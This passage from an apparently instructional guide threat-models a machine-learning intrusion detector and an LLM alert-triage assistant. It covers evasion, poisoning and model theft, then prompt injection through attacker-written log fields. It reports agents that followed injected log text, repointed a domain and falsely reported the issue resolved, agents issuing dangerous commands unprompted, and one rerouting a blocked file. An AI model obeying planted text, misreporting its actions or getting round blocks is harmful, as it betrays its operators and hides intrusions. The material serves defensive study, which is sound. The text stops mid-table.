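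The company can also narrow that range with its own data. After any confirmed intrusion, an analyst can look up the detector's scores for the intruder's flows. A series of blocked connections followed by one just below the alert threshold would suggest probing. A single flow that scored far below the threshold, with no failed attempts beforehand, would be more worrying, because the intruder may have practised on a stolen copy of the detector.

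## Step five: choosing and testing mitigations

In the last step, the team decides what to do about each threat on its ranked list. A measure that looks convincing can fail as soon as an attacker learns how it works, or cause more false alarms than the analysts can review. The team therefore tests each measure it chooses and records the residual risk, the risk that remains once the measure is in place.

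### Four answers to a threat

A team can answer a threat in four ways:

- **Remove the feature.** If the invented company stopped labelling unflagged flows automatically, no intruder could use those labels to train the detector slowly. But the company would also lose nearly all its examples of harmless traffic.
- **Reduce the risk.** A second login factor, such as a code from an analyst's phone, makes a stolen password much less useful.
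- **Transfer the risk.** Insurance could pay the legal costs after a theft of customer records, though it couldn't get the records back.
- **Accept the risk.** The company might do nothing about membership inference, which is a small risk for this detector. It should record who made that decision and what would change it.

For most threats, the right response is to reduce the risk by preventing the threat, detecting it or limiting the harm. Teams tend to concentrate on prevention. The classifier in the invented example already misses 5 malicious flows a day, so the company also needs measures that work after a miss, such as limiting which machines can open the customer records.

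### Filling the gap in the thesis's table

Alatwi's table groups countermeasures by the six STRIDE categories. It lists multi-factor authentication and digital signatures against spoofing, integrity checks and audit logs against tampering, and load balancing against denial of service. She warns that such measures can reduce performance. The thesis has no matching table for the 22 attacks in her attack tree. For those, she only names missing controls as vulnerabilities.

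Conventional measures such as digital signatures can't fill this gap alone. Foundjem and colleagues list firewalls, antivirus software and patching as common defences against traditional threats. For trained models, they list adversarial training, secure model architectures and differential privacy, which adds noise to limit any single training record's influence on the result.

The table below suggests measures for the invented detector:

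| Threat | Prevent | Detect | Limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Train the model on disguised attacks; rely less on features that senders control | Raise an alert when several models disagree about a flow | Restrict which machines can open customer records |
| Poisoning | Check unusual flows before training on them; cap each machine's share of the training data | Compare each day's training data with earlier days; test new models on recordings that analysts have checked | Return to an earlier model and retrain without the suspect flows |
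| Extraction | Reveal as little of the output as possible; delete retired models | Look for machines with many blocked connections; log every copy of a model file | Change the features, so that a stolen copy becomes less useful |
| Tampering with outputs | Require a second login factor, and a second person's approval to change the alert threshold | Send a harmless imitation of an attack through the detector every hour and check that it raises an alert | Build a maximum threshold into the response software |

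Several of these ideas come from Marshall and colleagues. They recommend alerts when classifiers disagree strongly, especially about inputs from one user or a small group, and daily checks for shifts in the training data. They also ask whether a team could return to an earlier model after an attack.

That last idea conflicts with deleting retired models. The company could keep one or two earlier versions and protect them as carefully as the current one.

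### How the model-level defences work

*Adversarial training* teaches a model to recognise disguised attacks. In its strongest form, the training algorithm searches for the most damaging disguise of each malicious flow and then adjusts the parameters to catch it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x' \in R(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the ordinary training formula with a search inside it. $R(x_i)$ is the set of altered flows that an attacker could produce from flow $x_i$. For a harmless flow, it contains only the flow itself. If the search takes ten steps, and each uses about as much computing as an ordinary training step, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing.

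The team has to choose $R$ to match what senders can do. *NetGuise* (2026), a method for disguising traffic from a censor's classifier, has a realistic set of rules. The attacker can pad and delay packets, but can't shrink, delete or reorder them. By default, the disguise can add at most 30% to the traffic's volume and 50% to its duration. A wider $R$ would protect against more disguises, but more harmless flows would look like disguised attacks, and the false-positive rate would probably rise.

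One form of adversarial training saves compute by calculating the disguises once and adding them to the training data. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns, based on earlier research on image recognition, that this quickly fails against attackers who adapt. Only training that keeps searching for new disguises has given meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of change the search covers.

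*Ensembles* combine several models, for example by majority vote. Suppose a disguised flow has a probability $p$ of fooling each of three models, independently of the others. The probability that it fools the majority is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If $p$ is 18%, the flow gets past the vote in about 9% of cases. If $p$ is 85%, it gets past in about 94%. Voting helps against weak attacks but makes strong ones more successful. In practice, models trained on the same data often share weaknesses, which reduces the benefit. The company also has to run several models on every flow.

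*Dropping features that attackers control* prevents them from using those features to disguise an attack. For the invented detector, these include packet sizes and timing. But these features also help the model recognise ordinary attacks, so the detector may miss more of them without them. A less drastic option that Marshall and colleagues recommend is monotonic classification, in which a feature can move the score in only one direction. If extra bytes can never make a flow look more harmless, padding it won't help an attacker evade detection.

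The team can also look for features that attackers can't change without giving up their goal. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that detects secret model training using physical measurements that the adversary can't suppress without stopping the training. For the invented detector, a comparable feature might be the total data a machine sends out in a month. An intruder who wants 20 gigabytes of records (an illustrative figure) can split them into small transfers, but the total stays the same unless the intruder compresses them. However, machines that make backups would also have high totals.

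*Screening training data* aims to remove poisoned examples before the model learns from them. In Reject on Negative Impact, one of the methods Marshall and colleagues list, the team trains one model with a new batch of data and one without it, and rejects the batch if it increases errors on a test set by more than a chosen amount. The method depends on the test set, so the invented company couldn't use its automatically labelled flows as that set.

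Screening can also reject harmless traffic because it is new. After the company installs different backup software, a strict screen might exclude the software's traffic from the training data, and the detector would continue to block the backups.

*Limiting feedback* makes it harder for attackers to learn from their attempts. A company can hide scores, delay responses or, as Marshall and colleagues suggest, enforce a minimum time between queries. This slows down an attacker who tests on the live system but not one who tests offline, so it doesn't replace making the model harder to fool. *NetGuise*, for example, assumes an attacker who has no access to the censor's classifier, trains substitutes on separately collected traffic, and uses them to prepare the disguise.

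### Alatwi's experiment on resilience

Alatwi compared these approaches on about 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, a public collection that merges several datasets of network traffic. About 82% of the flows were harmless. She trained 15 models, then used eight attack methods to alter malicious records until they fooled one of the models, a neural network. She then tested whether the altered records also fooled the other models. Attacks often transfer between models, so an attacker may not need access to the model a company uses.

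Good results on ordinary data were a poor guide to resilience. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught 97% of the attacks in the original test data but only 65% when the altered records were included. The average for all 15 models fell from 87% to 67%.

She then tested three defences:

- **Baseline ensembles** combined the strongest models by majority vote, by averaging their scores, or with another model that learned from their outputs.
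- **Adversarially trained models** learned from altered records as well as ordinary ones. They had three possible answers: normal, attack and adversarial.
- **An adversarially trained ensemble** combined several versions of one such model, which builds decision trees in sequence to correct earlier errors.

The attacker succeeds on an altered record if the model classifies it as normal. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that the model identifies correctly, averaged across the classes.

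| Defence | Attack success rate | Balanced accuracy with altered records | Resilience index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of 15 models) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Baseline ensembles | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Adversarially trained models (average) | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The last column is a measure that Alatwi introduced to summarise the results. If $B$ is balanced accuracy, $F$ is the average F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) and $S$ is the attack success rate, the index is

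$$\frac{B + F - S + 1}{3}$$

The thesis gives the success rate before the best defence as 0.41 in its summary, but as 0.56 in the chapter. The formula suggests that 0.56 is more likely to be right. The undefended models had an average F1 score of 0.80, so a success rate of 0.56 gives an index of 0.68, which matches the thesis, while 0.41 would give 0.73. Alatwi's claim that adversarial training reduced the success rate by 44.46% is still inconsistent, because a fall from 0.56 to 0.25 is about 55%.

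The best defence's average of 0.03 comes entirely from one of the eight attacks. Zeroth Order Optimization succeeded 27% of the time, and the other seven never succeeded. An attacker can choose the method that works best, so 27% is a better measure of the remaining weakness. The same method almost never worked in Alatwi's experiment on realism, which used other datasets, so a company can't rule out an attack just because it failed against somebody else's detector.

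The ensembles behaved much as the voting formula suggests. Projected Gradient Descent, one of the strongest attacks, succeeded against them 98% of the time, while a weak variant of another attack, Carlini-Wagner, succeeded only 9% of the time. Adversarial training had the opposite strengths, with the same two attacks succeeding 5% and 39% of the time. This is a good argument for combining the two defences.

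The results are less convincing as a forecast of how the defence would perform on a real network. Alatwi used the same eight methods for training and testing, and she aimed the altered records at the original neural network instead of the defended ensemble. She also changed feature values directly, without producing traffic. A separate model identified, with 97% accuracy, which method had altered a record, so the methods seem to leave recognisable traces. The ensemble may have learned to detect those traces, which an intruder who shapes real traffic wouldn't necessarily leave.

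False alarms are another problem. The thesis doesn't give false-positive rates, but readers can calculate one for the undefended version of the model behind the best ensemble. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.96 on ordinary data and caught 98% of attacks, so it must have identified

$$2 \times 0.96 - 0.98 = 0.94$$

of the harmless flows correctly. It therefore flagged about 6% of them. On the invented company's network, this would mean about 60,000 false alarms a day. The company could raise the alert threshold until the rate fell to 0.01%, but the model would then catch fewer attacks, and nobody knows how well the defence would work at that setting.

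Newer work supports the combination of defences but doesn't settle these questions. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026), the same researcher under a different spelling of her name, repeats the results and describes their limits more clearly. She warns that they aren't a universal guarantee, and that they measure changes to features rather than packets. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also combines an ensemble with adversarial training, and reports better robustness on two benchmarks. Its review of earlier work includes attacks on real traffic that evaded detectors more than 97% of the time.

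### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A test with ready-made attacks measures protection against people who don't know the defence exists. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that such tests overestimate security, because a resourceful attacker will adapt to the defence and exploit its weaknesses. Suppose the invented company held back all transfers over, say, 40 megabytes for an analyst to check. Old attack recordings might contain many larger transfers, so the rule would look effective, but anybody who knew the rule would send 39 megabytes at a time.

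Recent work on language models and AI agents describes many defences that failed such tests. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study that bypassed 12 defences and another that bypassed all eight it tested. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) attributes the problem to attackers being able to revise their approach after each failure, while a fixed defence stays the same after each attack it blocks. In that paper's own experiment, adaptive attacks defeated both fixed defences.

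Some defences keep part of their effect against attacks adapted to them. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a guard for AI agents against such attacks, using the same attack budget as without the guard. The attack success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% in one of six risk categories, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in another. A team using this guard would have to record the residual risk separately for each category, since averaging them would obscure how little the guard helped in the second.

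A defence can also keep working because the defender changes it. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) tested a defence that switches parts of models according to a strategy found by search. When an attacker prepared for one strategy, the defender could rerun the search and use a different one, which still reduced the attack's effect. The invented company could similarly vary how long it waits before blocking a connection, so that even an attacker who knows about the delay can't predict its length.

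These percentages don't carry over to an intrusion detector. A person attacking a language model can reword a text in countless ways, while traffic has to keep working after a change. But the reason for testing with informed attackers is the same, and the company could run its test in five stages:

1. **Set the knowledge.** The tester knows how the detector and its defences work and has a copy of the model, since an old file might leak. Random choices, such as the length of each delay, stay secret.
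2. **Use real traffic.** The tester changes working connections on a separate network and checks that they still deliver their data.
3. **Allow learning.** After each failure, the tester can change tactics, up to a limit on time or attempts.
4. **Hold something back.** The team tests the detector on a kind of disguise that it didn't use in training.
5. **Report the worst result.** The team records the most successful kind of attack, along with the false-positive rate at which it measured the result.

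*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* shows how to do the fourth stage. Over five rounds, the researchers alternately improved the attacks and the classifier, which produced 20 families of evasion strategies. They then tested the classifier on each family after training it on the other 19. This gives some idea of how well it would detect an unfamiliar strategy, although a real attacker might find one unlike any of the 20.

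### The attack tree after three measures

In the original attack tree, the criminal group could keep its traffic undetected by stealing an analyst's login, which would take 7 days of effort. The company now considers three measures. All figures are illustrative.

A second login factor raises the effort of stealing a usable login from 6 days to 20, because the group needs the analyst's phone as well as the password.

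Delayed blocking slows the testing of disguised traffic, because a random delay makes it harder to tell which failed connections the detector caused. If the group has to repeat each of its 100 tries five times, testing takes 25 days instead of 5, at 20 tries a day.

With reviewed labels, injecting training data takes 15 days of effort instead of 4. The software keeps unusual transfers out of the training data until an analyst has looked at them, so the group has to make its transfers look more ordinary and increase their size more slowly.

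| Measures in place | Evade the classifier | Poison the training data | Suppress the alerts | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 7 |
| Second login factor | 10 | 11 | 20 + 1 = 21 | 10 |
| Also delayed blocking | 3 + 2 + 25 = 30 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| Also reviewed labels | 30 | 7 + 15 = 22 | 21 | 21 |

The measures add a total of 45 days across separate steps, but the quickest route becomes only 14 days longer. Delayed blocking adds the most days, but on its own it would not lengthen the quickest route, because the stolen login would still take 7 days. The team should therefore strengthen the quickest route first and recalculate after every change. Strengthening the login further would now help little, because poisoning takes only one day longer.

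Delayed blocking would add little to the group's effort if software ran the tests unattended, so evasion would again take the least effort of any route. The group would still have to wait for weeks, which would give the analysts more time to notice the alerts.

Defenders would have to notice the attempts, because a transfer can finish before the block takes effect. If each of the 20 daily attempts carried 50 megabytes of customer records, the group would copy 20 gigabytes in 20 days without ever fooling the classifier. The system should therefore send alerts immediately and count them automatically.

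The tree also omits the route through a stolen retired model, which takes $t + 3$ days if the theft takes $t$ days. None of the three measures affects this route. If the group can steal a retired model in less than 18 days, this route is faster than any in the table. Deleting most of the retired models is probably the easiest improvement left.

### Residual risk and the cost in false alarms

For each measure, the team records an owner, a test and the residual risk. The entries below are illustrative.

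| Measure | Owner | Test | Residual risk | Effect on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second login factor | Head of security | A tester with an analyst's password tries to change the threshold, including through the password-reset procedure | An intruder takes over a session that an analyst has already opened | None |
| Delayed blocking | Network manager | A tester who knows about the delay tries to work out which flows the detector flagged | Small transfers finish before the block | None, but analysts may be able to save some legitimate connections |
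| Reviewed labels | Lead analyst | On a copy of the system, a tester slowly increases the size of transfers over several rounds of retraining | Transfers that look ordinary enough to escape review still enter the training data | May rise, because the model learns about new harmless traffic later |
| Adversarial training | Data scientist | A tester with a copy of the model disguises working traffic | Disguises that the training didn't cover | Likely to rise unless the team raises the alert threshold |
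| Deleting retired models | Data scientist | A colleague searches backups and old servers for forgotten copies | Theft of the current model or of a copy kept for emergencies | None |

The last column matters because the analysts can handle only 200 alerts a day. If they also check $v$ unflagged flows, each of which takes as long as an alert, the false-positive rate $r$ has to satisfy

$$95 + 999{,}900 \times r + v \le 200$$

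Reviewing five labels a day would use up all the spare capacity, so $r$ can't exceed the present 0.01%. Even a slight rise in false alarms would leave some alerts unread. The company could hire another analyst or combine alerts about the same machine. Marshall and colleagues recommend limiting the number of alerts from a single source, but combining alerts seems safer because a strict limit could hide an intruder's later activity.

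Adversarial training needs a different comparison. The team can raise the alert threshold until the false-positive rate returns to 0.01%, then count how many attacks the model still catches. Suppose it now catches 92% of ordinary malicious flows instead of 95%, but 70% of disguised ones instead of 30% (illustrative figures). If $d$ is the share of malicious flows that attackers disguise, the new model catches more overall when

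$$92(1-d) + 70d > 95(1-d) + 30d$$

This is true if $d$ is greater than about 7%. Evidence that most attackers use simple methods suggests the real share could be lower, in which case the company would catch fewer attacks with the defence than without it. The defence might still be worthwhile if the disguised flows were the ones carrying customer records. The head of security should decide, and should record the assumed share of disguised traffic next to the residual risk so that the team can revisit the choice when it has better data.

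## Applying the steps to a detector that uses a language model

The invented company's analysts receive about 195 alerts a day and can review 200, so they would welcome an assistant. Suppose the company gives them one built on a large language model, a trained model that reads text and writes a continuation of it. For each alert, the assistant reads the related logs and writes a summary. It also has two tools: it can close an alert, and it can isolate a machine by cutting it off from the network. On an ordinary day it closes about 100 alerts as false alarms and leaves 95 to the analysts. (All figures about the company are illustrative.)

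The classifier hasn't changed. Because it receives only numbers, the team marked prompt injection as "not applicable" when it checked its list against MITRE ATLAS. But the assistant reads text that attackers can write, so the team has to go through the five steps again.

### New assets

The company's *instructions* set out how the assistant should handle alerts, so anyone who could edit them would influence every verdict. The *tool permissions* determine which alerts the assistant may close and which machines it may isolate. The *case history* holds earlier alerts with their summaries and outcomes. The assistant consults it for similar cases, so one false summary could mislead it for months. Integrity is the most important security property for all three.

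The analysts' verdicts, already on the list of assets, used to be labels that a person had checked. If the labelling software treats every closed alert as a "harmless" verdict, the assistant now supplies about half of the labels for flagged flows, and anyone who fools the assistant also poisons the classifier's training data. The company could leave the assistant's verdicts out of training, but then the classifier would have few examples of its own false alarms to learn from and might keep repeating them.

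### Text that outsiders can write

Attackers choose much of what a log contains. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, list browser strings, web addresses, domain-name lookups and attempted usernames among the fields an attacker controls. An intruder who has taken over a laptop may also be able to change its hostname. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that designers should always assume an adversary can write text that appears word for word in *telemetry*, the logs and measurements a system records about itself. Decoys, which are fake resources that defenders set out to attract intruders, increase this exposure because an intruder can expect a defender to read any text left there.

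Blocking a request doesn't keep its text out of the log. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that in August 2026 the security start-up Tenet demonstrated this with Cloudflare's firewall, which blocked a request but logged it in full. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent followed instructions in the logged text, pointed the company's domain at the attacker and reported the issue as resolved. This worked in 9 of 10 tries against Claude Code, a coding agent. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, so the figure needs independent confirmation. The invented detector has the same weakness. A blocked connection is no longer just a failure for the intruder, because it raises an alert that prompts the assistant to read the logs.

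The team can test which fields carry outsiders' text. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) studied agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. They built a tool that sends malformed requests to an application, because applications tend to log errors with the input that caused them. On a test version of a social network, 120 requests produced 29 records that contained the attacker's text.

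The case history is also part of the attack surface, even though the company's own software writes it. In another of Tenet's demonstrations, one AI system adopted a false fix as its own conclusion, and a second system accepted it.

### An adversary who can practise at home

The criminal group can't buy a copy of the company's classifier to practise on. But if the assistant uses a commercial language model, anyone can rent the same model, write imitation logs and test different wordings without sending the company any traffic. The limit of 140 tries a week then hardly matters. This testing doesn't require gradients, and software can do it. Tenet used one AI session to attack another, and each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept.

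The group also needs little knowledge of the company. Pasquini and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know which language model the target uses or which inputs it logs. Their attacker did need to know what a believable fault report looks like, so the skill required is closer to a system administrator's than to a machine-learning researcher's. When the researchers replaced their tailored texts with ten standard injection prompts from public sources, every attempt failed, and in more than half of the runs the agent recognised the text as malicious.

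The change is larger for the outsider with no foothold. Visitors to the company's public website could already add flows to the training data, but now they can also send text directly to the assistant through their browser strings.

### Why a log entry can act as an instruction

A language model receives everything as one sequence of text:

$$\text{output} = f_\theta(\text{instructions} \,\Vert\, \text{question} \,\Vert\, \text{logs})$$

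The symbol $\Vert$ means that the texts follow one another. Training can make the model give the company's instructions more weight than the logs, but this arrangement doesn't guarantee it. The vulnerability is that the model doesn't reliably separate data from instructions. This weakness would exist without any attackers, so it passes the two-question test.

*Prompt injection* attacks exploit this vulnerability. The attacker either types text into the system (direct injection) or puts it in something the system will read later, such as a web page or a log (indirect injection). In Potter's pattern, the main threat to the invented company is "A criminal group puts misleading text into a log, so that the assistant closes the alert about its laptop, because it wants to keep copying customer records." Other injected text might get a healthy server isolated or only make the summary sound harmless.

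*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant as a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. The closest STRIDE category is elevation of privilege.

Injected text can contain instructions or false evidence. Pasquini and colleagues used false evidence, pairing a plausible but wrong explanation of an error with a harmful repair. The difference matters for defence because a model that never followed instructions in a log could still be misled by a false explanation in one.

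### What the experiments found

Several experiments have measured how often such texts work. *The blind sentinel* (Emerging Evaluations Project) tested a common design in which software searches the logs for relevant entries and gives only those to the model. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that can run commands on cloud systems.

| Study | System under test | What counted as a success | Success rate |
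|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | One model that labels, summarises and gives advice, without tools | The output hides or plays down an attack | 0% to 96%; 27% on average without defences |
| Karanjai and colleagues | Three commercial models that analyse logs | Hidden activity, false alarms, leaked data or hijacked output | 83% on average |
| Emerging Evaluations Project | Five small open models that summarise logs | The summary follows the injected text | 16% overall; 60% with ten log entries |
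| Shah | Eight models that can run commands | The agent's first dangerous command copies the injected one | 0% to 86%, depending on the model |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Agents that diagnose faults, with two models | The agent proposes the attacker's repair | 90% |

The rates aren't comparable because each study counted something different, but they do show which tasks are risky. Pandey and Bhujang tested 48 combinations of attack, defence and task on GPT-4o-mini, with 120 malicious log entries in each. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless, while false claims of authority did so in 68% of cases without a defence. Summarising was the most vulnerable task. Text that imitated the log's formatting succeeded 96% of the time, usually because the summary left out the attack or understated it. A monitor that checked only for the word "benign" would have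 missed nearly all of these cases.

The amount of text around the injection also matters. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's 2,250 runs, a single poisoned entry among ten succeeded 60.4% of the time, but no condition with 100 entries exceeded 1.2%. In some of the larger batches, the search never retrieved the poisoned entry, so it never reached the models. The invented assistant reads only the logs related to one alert, which puts it closer to the more dangerous ten-entry condition.

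Shah's results vary most between models. Llama 3.3 70B copied the injected command in 86.2% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied it in none of 160. Sonnet still issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of those trials, compared with none of 50 when the logs were harmless. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing was damaged.

Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials on three applications. A separate language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. The paper reports a 90% success rate for the attack, though its count of 20 failed runs gives 89%. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against the newer GPT-4.1. Both models are now old. Newer ones may resist the attack better, but Shah's results are a reason not to assume so, and the company has to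 test the model it uses with its own logs.

### Fewer permissions

The most dependable mitigation is to limit what the assistant can do. Shah notes that an agent which can only read can't run harmful commands, whatever the logs contain. Instructing the agent not to act is less dependable, because the instruction is only more text in the model's input, whereas separate software can enforce a permission. When Shah told the agents not to carry out any repairs, seven of the eight models copied the injected command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%.

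The invented company could allow the assistant to isolate at most five office machines a day and no servers. Even a completely hijacked assistant could then isolate only 0.25% of the company's 2,000 machines in a day. The company could also stop the assistant from closing alerts about any machine that can open the customer records. Tenet recommends denying agents outbound network access by default, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026). The assistant doesn't need to contact the internet, so the company would lose little by doing this.

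*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter set-up for cloud engineering that combines identity checks, narrow permissions and isolation. In its evaluation, each run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure. But permissions don't protect the summaries. Pandey and Bhujang's assistant had no tools, and its output could still have persuaded an analyst to ignore an intrusion.

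### Separating untrusted text

The simplest form of separation is to put tags around each log field and tell the model that the contents are data. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, this reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. Adding a keyword filter lowered it to 13.2%, and combining tags with a fixed set of permitted answers lowered it to 11.8%. These averages include two kinds of attack that rarely worked. The most effective attack still succeeded against 38% of summaries under the strictest defence.

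In Shah's test, three filters that look for injected instructions each caught at most one of 32 texts placed in a log, although they recognised the same texts outside it. Karanjai and colleagues had more success by combining input filters, stronger instructions and output checks. This cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still worked. They also found that an attacker can spread the text over several entries to get past filters that check one entry at a time.

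Pasquini and colleagues went further and removed the text. Their defence, AIOpsShield, works in two phases:

1. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends a harmless marker through every input the tool can find, then searches the telemetry for it. This shows which fields outsiders can fill, and the software builds a template for each kind of record.
2. While the agent is running, the software replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still tell that two records concern the same user.

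None of the attacks worked against agents with this defence. But the defence found the vulnerable fields with the same tool that delivered the attacks, so the test couldn't reveal fields that the tool had missed. The researchers acknowledge that an uncovered field would let an attack through, but they think this is unlikely if the defender, who can inspect the application's code, prepares thoroughly.

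The defence also suits fault diagnosis better than security work. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents rarely need user-supplied text to diagnose a fault. For an intrusion detector, that text may be the evidence, such as a web address containing an attack on a database. The researchers expect their attacks to transfer readily to AI-run security centres, but their defence may not transfer as well. The invented company could compromise by replacing the text with placeholders, giving the assistant the numbers it needs, such as the length of each field, and showing the original text only to analysts.

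### Human approval

Both Shah and Tenet recommend that a person approve risky actions. Evidence from other kinds of agent suggests that people approve too many. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided case by case approved 96 (40.3%) of the 238 overreaching actions shown in permission prompts. Writing rules in advance didn't help. In the first randomised sample, participants with their own written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case, although the policy group had only 16 participants.

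Too many approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. Analysts may also believe a false explanation because it contains genuine details. The agents in Pasquini and colleagues' study often added such details, including the exact version of a server, when the attacker had never supplied them.

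The invented company can't have analysts check every closed alert, since that would take as long as working without the assistant. It could ask them to check a random 20 of the 100 that the assistant closes each day. If an intruder needs ten alerts closed, the probability that an analyst sees at least one of them is about

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

Adding the 95 alerts that the assistant leaves open brings the total to 115 reviews a day. The analysts could use the remaining 85 to check labels, which they previously had almost no time to do.

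The calculation assumes that an analyst who sees a wrongly closed alert recognises the mistake, which is unlikely if they read only the assistant's summary. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that a summary is unsafe to act on unless readers can trace it to log lines and timestamps. Pandey and Bhujang want the model to cite the fields that support any verdict that an alert is harmless. The analysts should therefore start from the cited fields.

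### Two published threat models

*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, starts with assets, much as the five steps do. Karagjaur reviewed 45 sources and derived 13 classes of attack with 24 variants. He then linked them to assets such as training data, input data and model parameters, and added security requirements and countermeasures.

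OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications is shorter and better known, and its 2025 edition puts prompt injection first. Karagjaur objects that the list is a collection of top risks, not a comprehensive threat model. The objection is fair, because a company can't tell from a ranked list which of its own assets are exposed.

However, the OWASP list includes *excessive agency*, a threat that is important for the invented assistant but that the thesis barely covers. It means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. The thesis groups its threats under seven assets, and none of them is the set of tools that a model can use. Its practical test concerned jailbreaking, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model, but the company's analysts have little reason to do this to their own assistant. In the test, 78% of the applicable prompts produced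 harmful output from Mistral Small 3.1, and 70% still did with an official safety measure switched on.

OWASP also publishes guidance on prevention, which the Emerging Evaluations Project summarises as screening the text that a system fetches, screening its outputs, and comparing each proposed action with the user's original request. A stronger design uses two models, one that reads untrusted text but has no tools and another that controls the tools. In the invented company, the first model could fill in a form by choosing from fixed answers, and the second could use the form to decide whether to close the alert. An intruder could still cause a wrong answer on the form but couldn't pass free text to the second model.

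### Whether five steps are enough

Some researchers think the general method needs additions for systems like this. Foundjem and colleagues argue that conventional security frameworks lack threat modelling specific to machine learning. They collected 93 threats from incidents and research papers, and linked them to stages of a model's life and layers of technology.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls for continuous monitoring. In its example, a coding agent chooses software libraries using records of which ones have worked. An attacker falsifies the records, so the agent recommends a malicious library. Screening the records for instructions wouldn't help, because they contain none. A monitor could check whether one source supplies most of the bad results. The invented company could similarly count closed alerts for each machine, and a laptop with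 ten in a week would stand out.

Others apply the general method unchanged. *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, from the Shostack + Friends Blog, uses ordinary data flow sketches and distinguishes between threats *to* a machine-learning system, such as model theft, and threats *from* it, such as a phishing email that a model writes. The threats Karagjaur covers are specific to language models, but his method follows a general risk management model for information systems.

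The more tools the system has, the harder it is to review everything it could do. If it has $m$ tools and takes $k$ actions in a row, there are $m^k$ possible sequences, not counting the choice of target for each action. With five actions, two tools give 32 sequences, which a team could review in an afternoon, but 20 tools give 3.2 million. A sequence can also be harmful even if each action in it is harmless. Closing one alert about a laptop is routine, but closing ten in a row could hide an intrusion.

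*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests approval screens for this problem. Its 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four screens, one of which arranged the evidence around the combined consequences of an agent's actions. The study included both legitimate and unsafe requests, so a screen that made people refuse everything wouldn't look like a success. The company could test its own screen on its analysts in the same way.

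For an assistant with two tools, the five steps are enough, and monitoring fits into the fifth as a way to detect threats. If the company let the assistant run any command, the team could no longer list what might happen and would have to monitor the assistant's actions. In both cases, the assistant belongs in the adversary model, like the agent that kept rerouting a blocked file. Shah also gave his agents harmless logs, some of which described completed repairs. Even without an attacker, Llama 3.3 70B issued dangerous commands in 22 of 50 such trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 9.

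## Judging a finished threat model and keeping it current

The team adds a review at the end to answer Shostack's fourth question, "Did we do a good job?" The reviewer should be someone who didn't write the document, because those who wrote it are likely to overlook the same things twice.

### What a reviewer should check

The reviewer starts by comparing the diagram with the running system, since the later steps all depend on it. At the invented company, the reviewer could ask the data scientist where last week's training data came from and look for each source on the diagram. Four checks follow:

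- **Every element of the diagram has an answer.** Each combination of element and STRIDE category needs either a threat or a reason why none applies. A blank could mean that the team found nothing or that it ran out of time.
- **Every threat names an asset, an actor and a vulnerability.** Without the asset, nobody can estimate the loss. Without the actor, nobody can judge how likely the threat is, and without the vulnerability, there is nothing to fix.
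- **Every mitigation has a test.** The entry should give the date and result of the last test, or say when the first one will take place.
- **Every accepted risk has a person's name beside it.** That person needs the authority to accept the loss. The data scientist, for example, can't accept the theft of customer records on behalf of the head of customer services.

An entry can pass these checks and still be useless if its wording is vague. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, want a description to identify the design flaw and propose mitigations, explain why the threat matters, and fit the particular system. The table applies these criteria to a weak entry about the invented detector (all figures are illustrative):

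| Part of the entry | Weak version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
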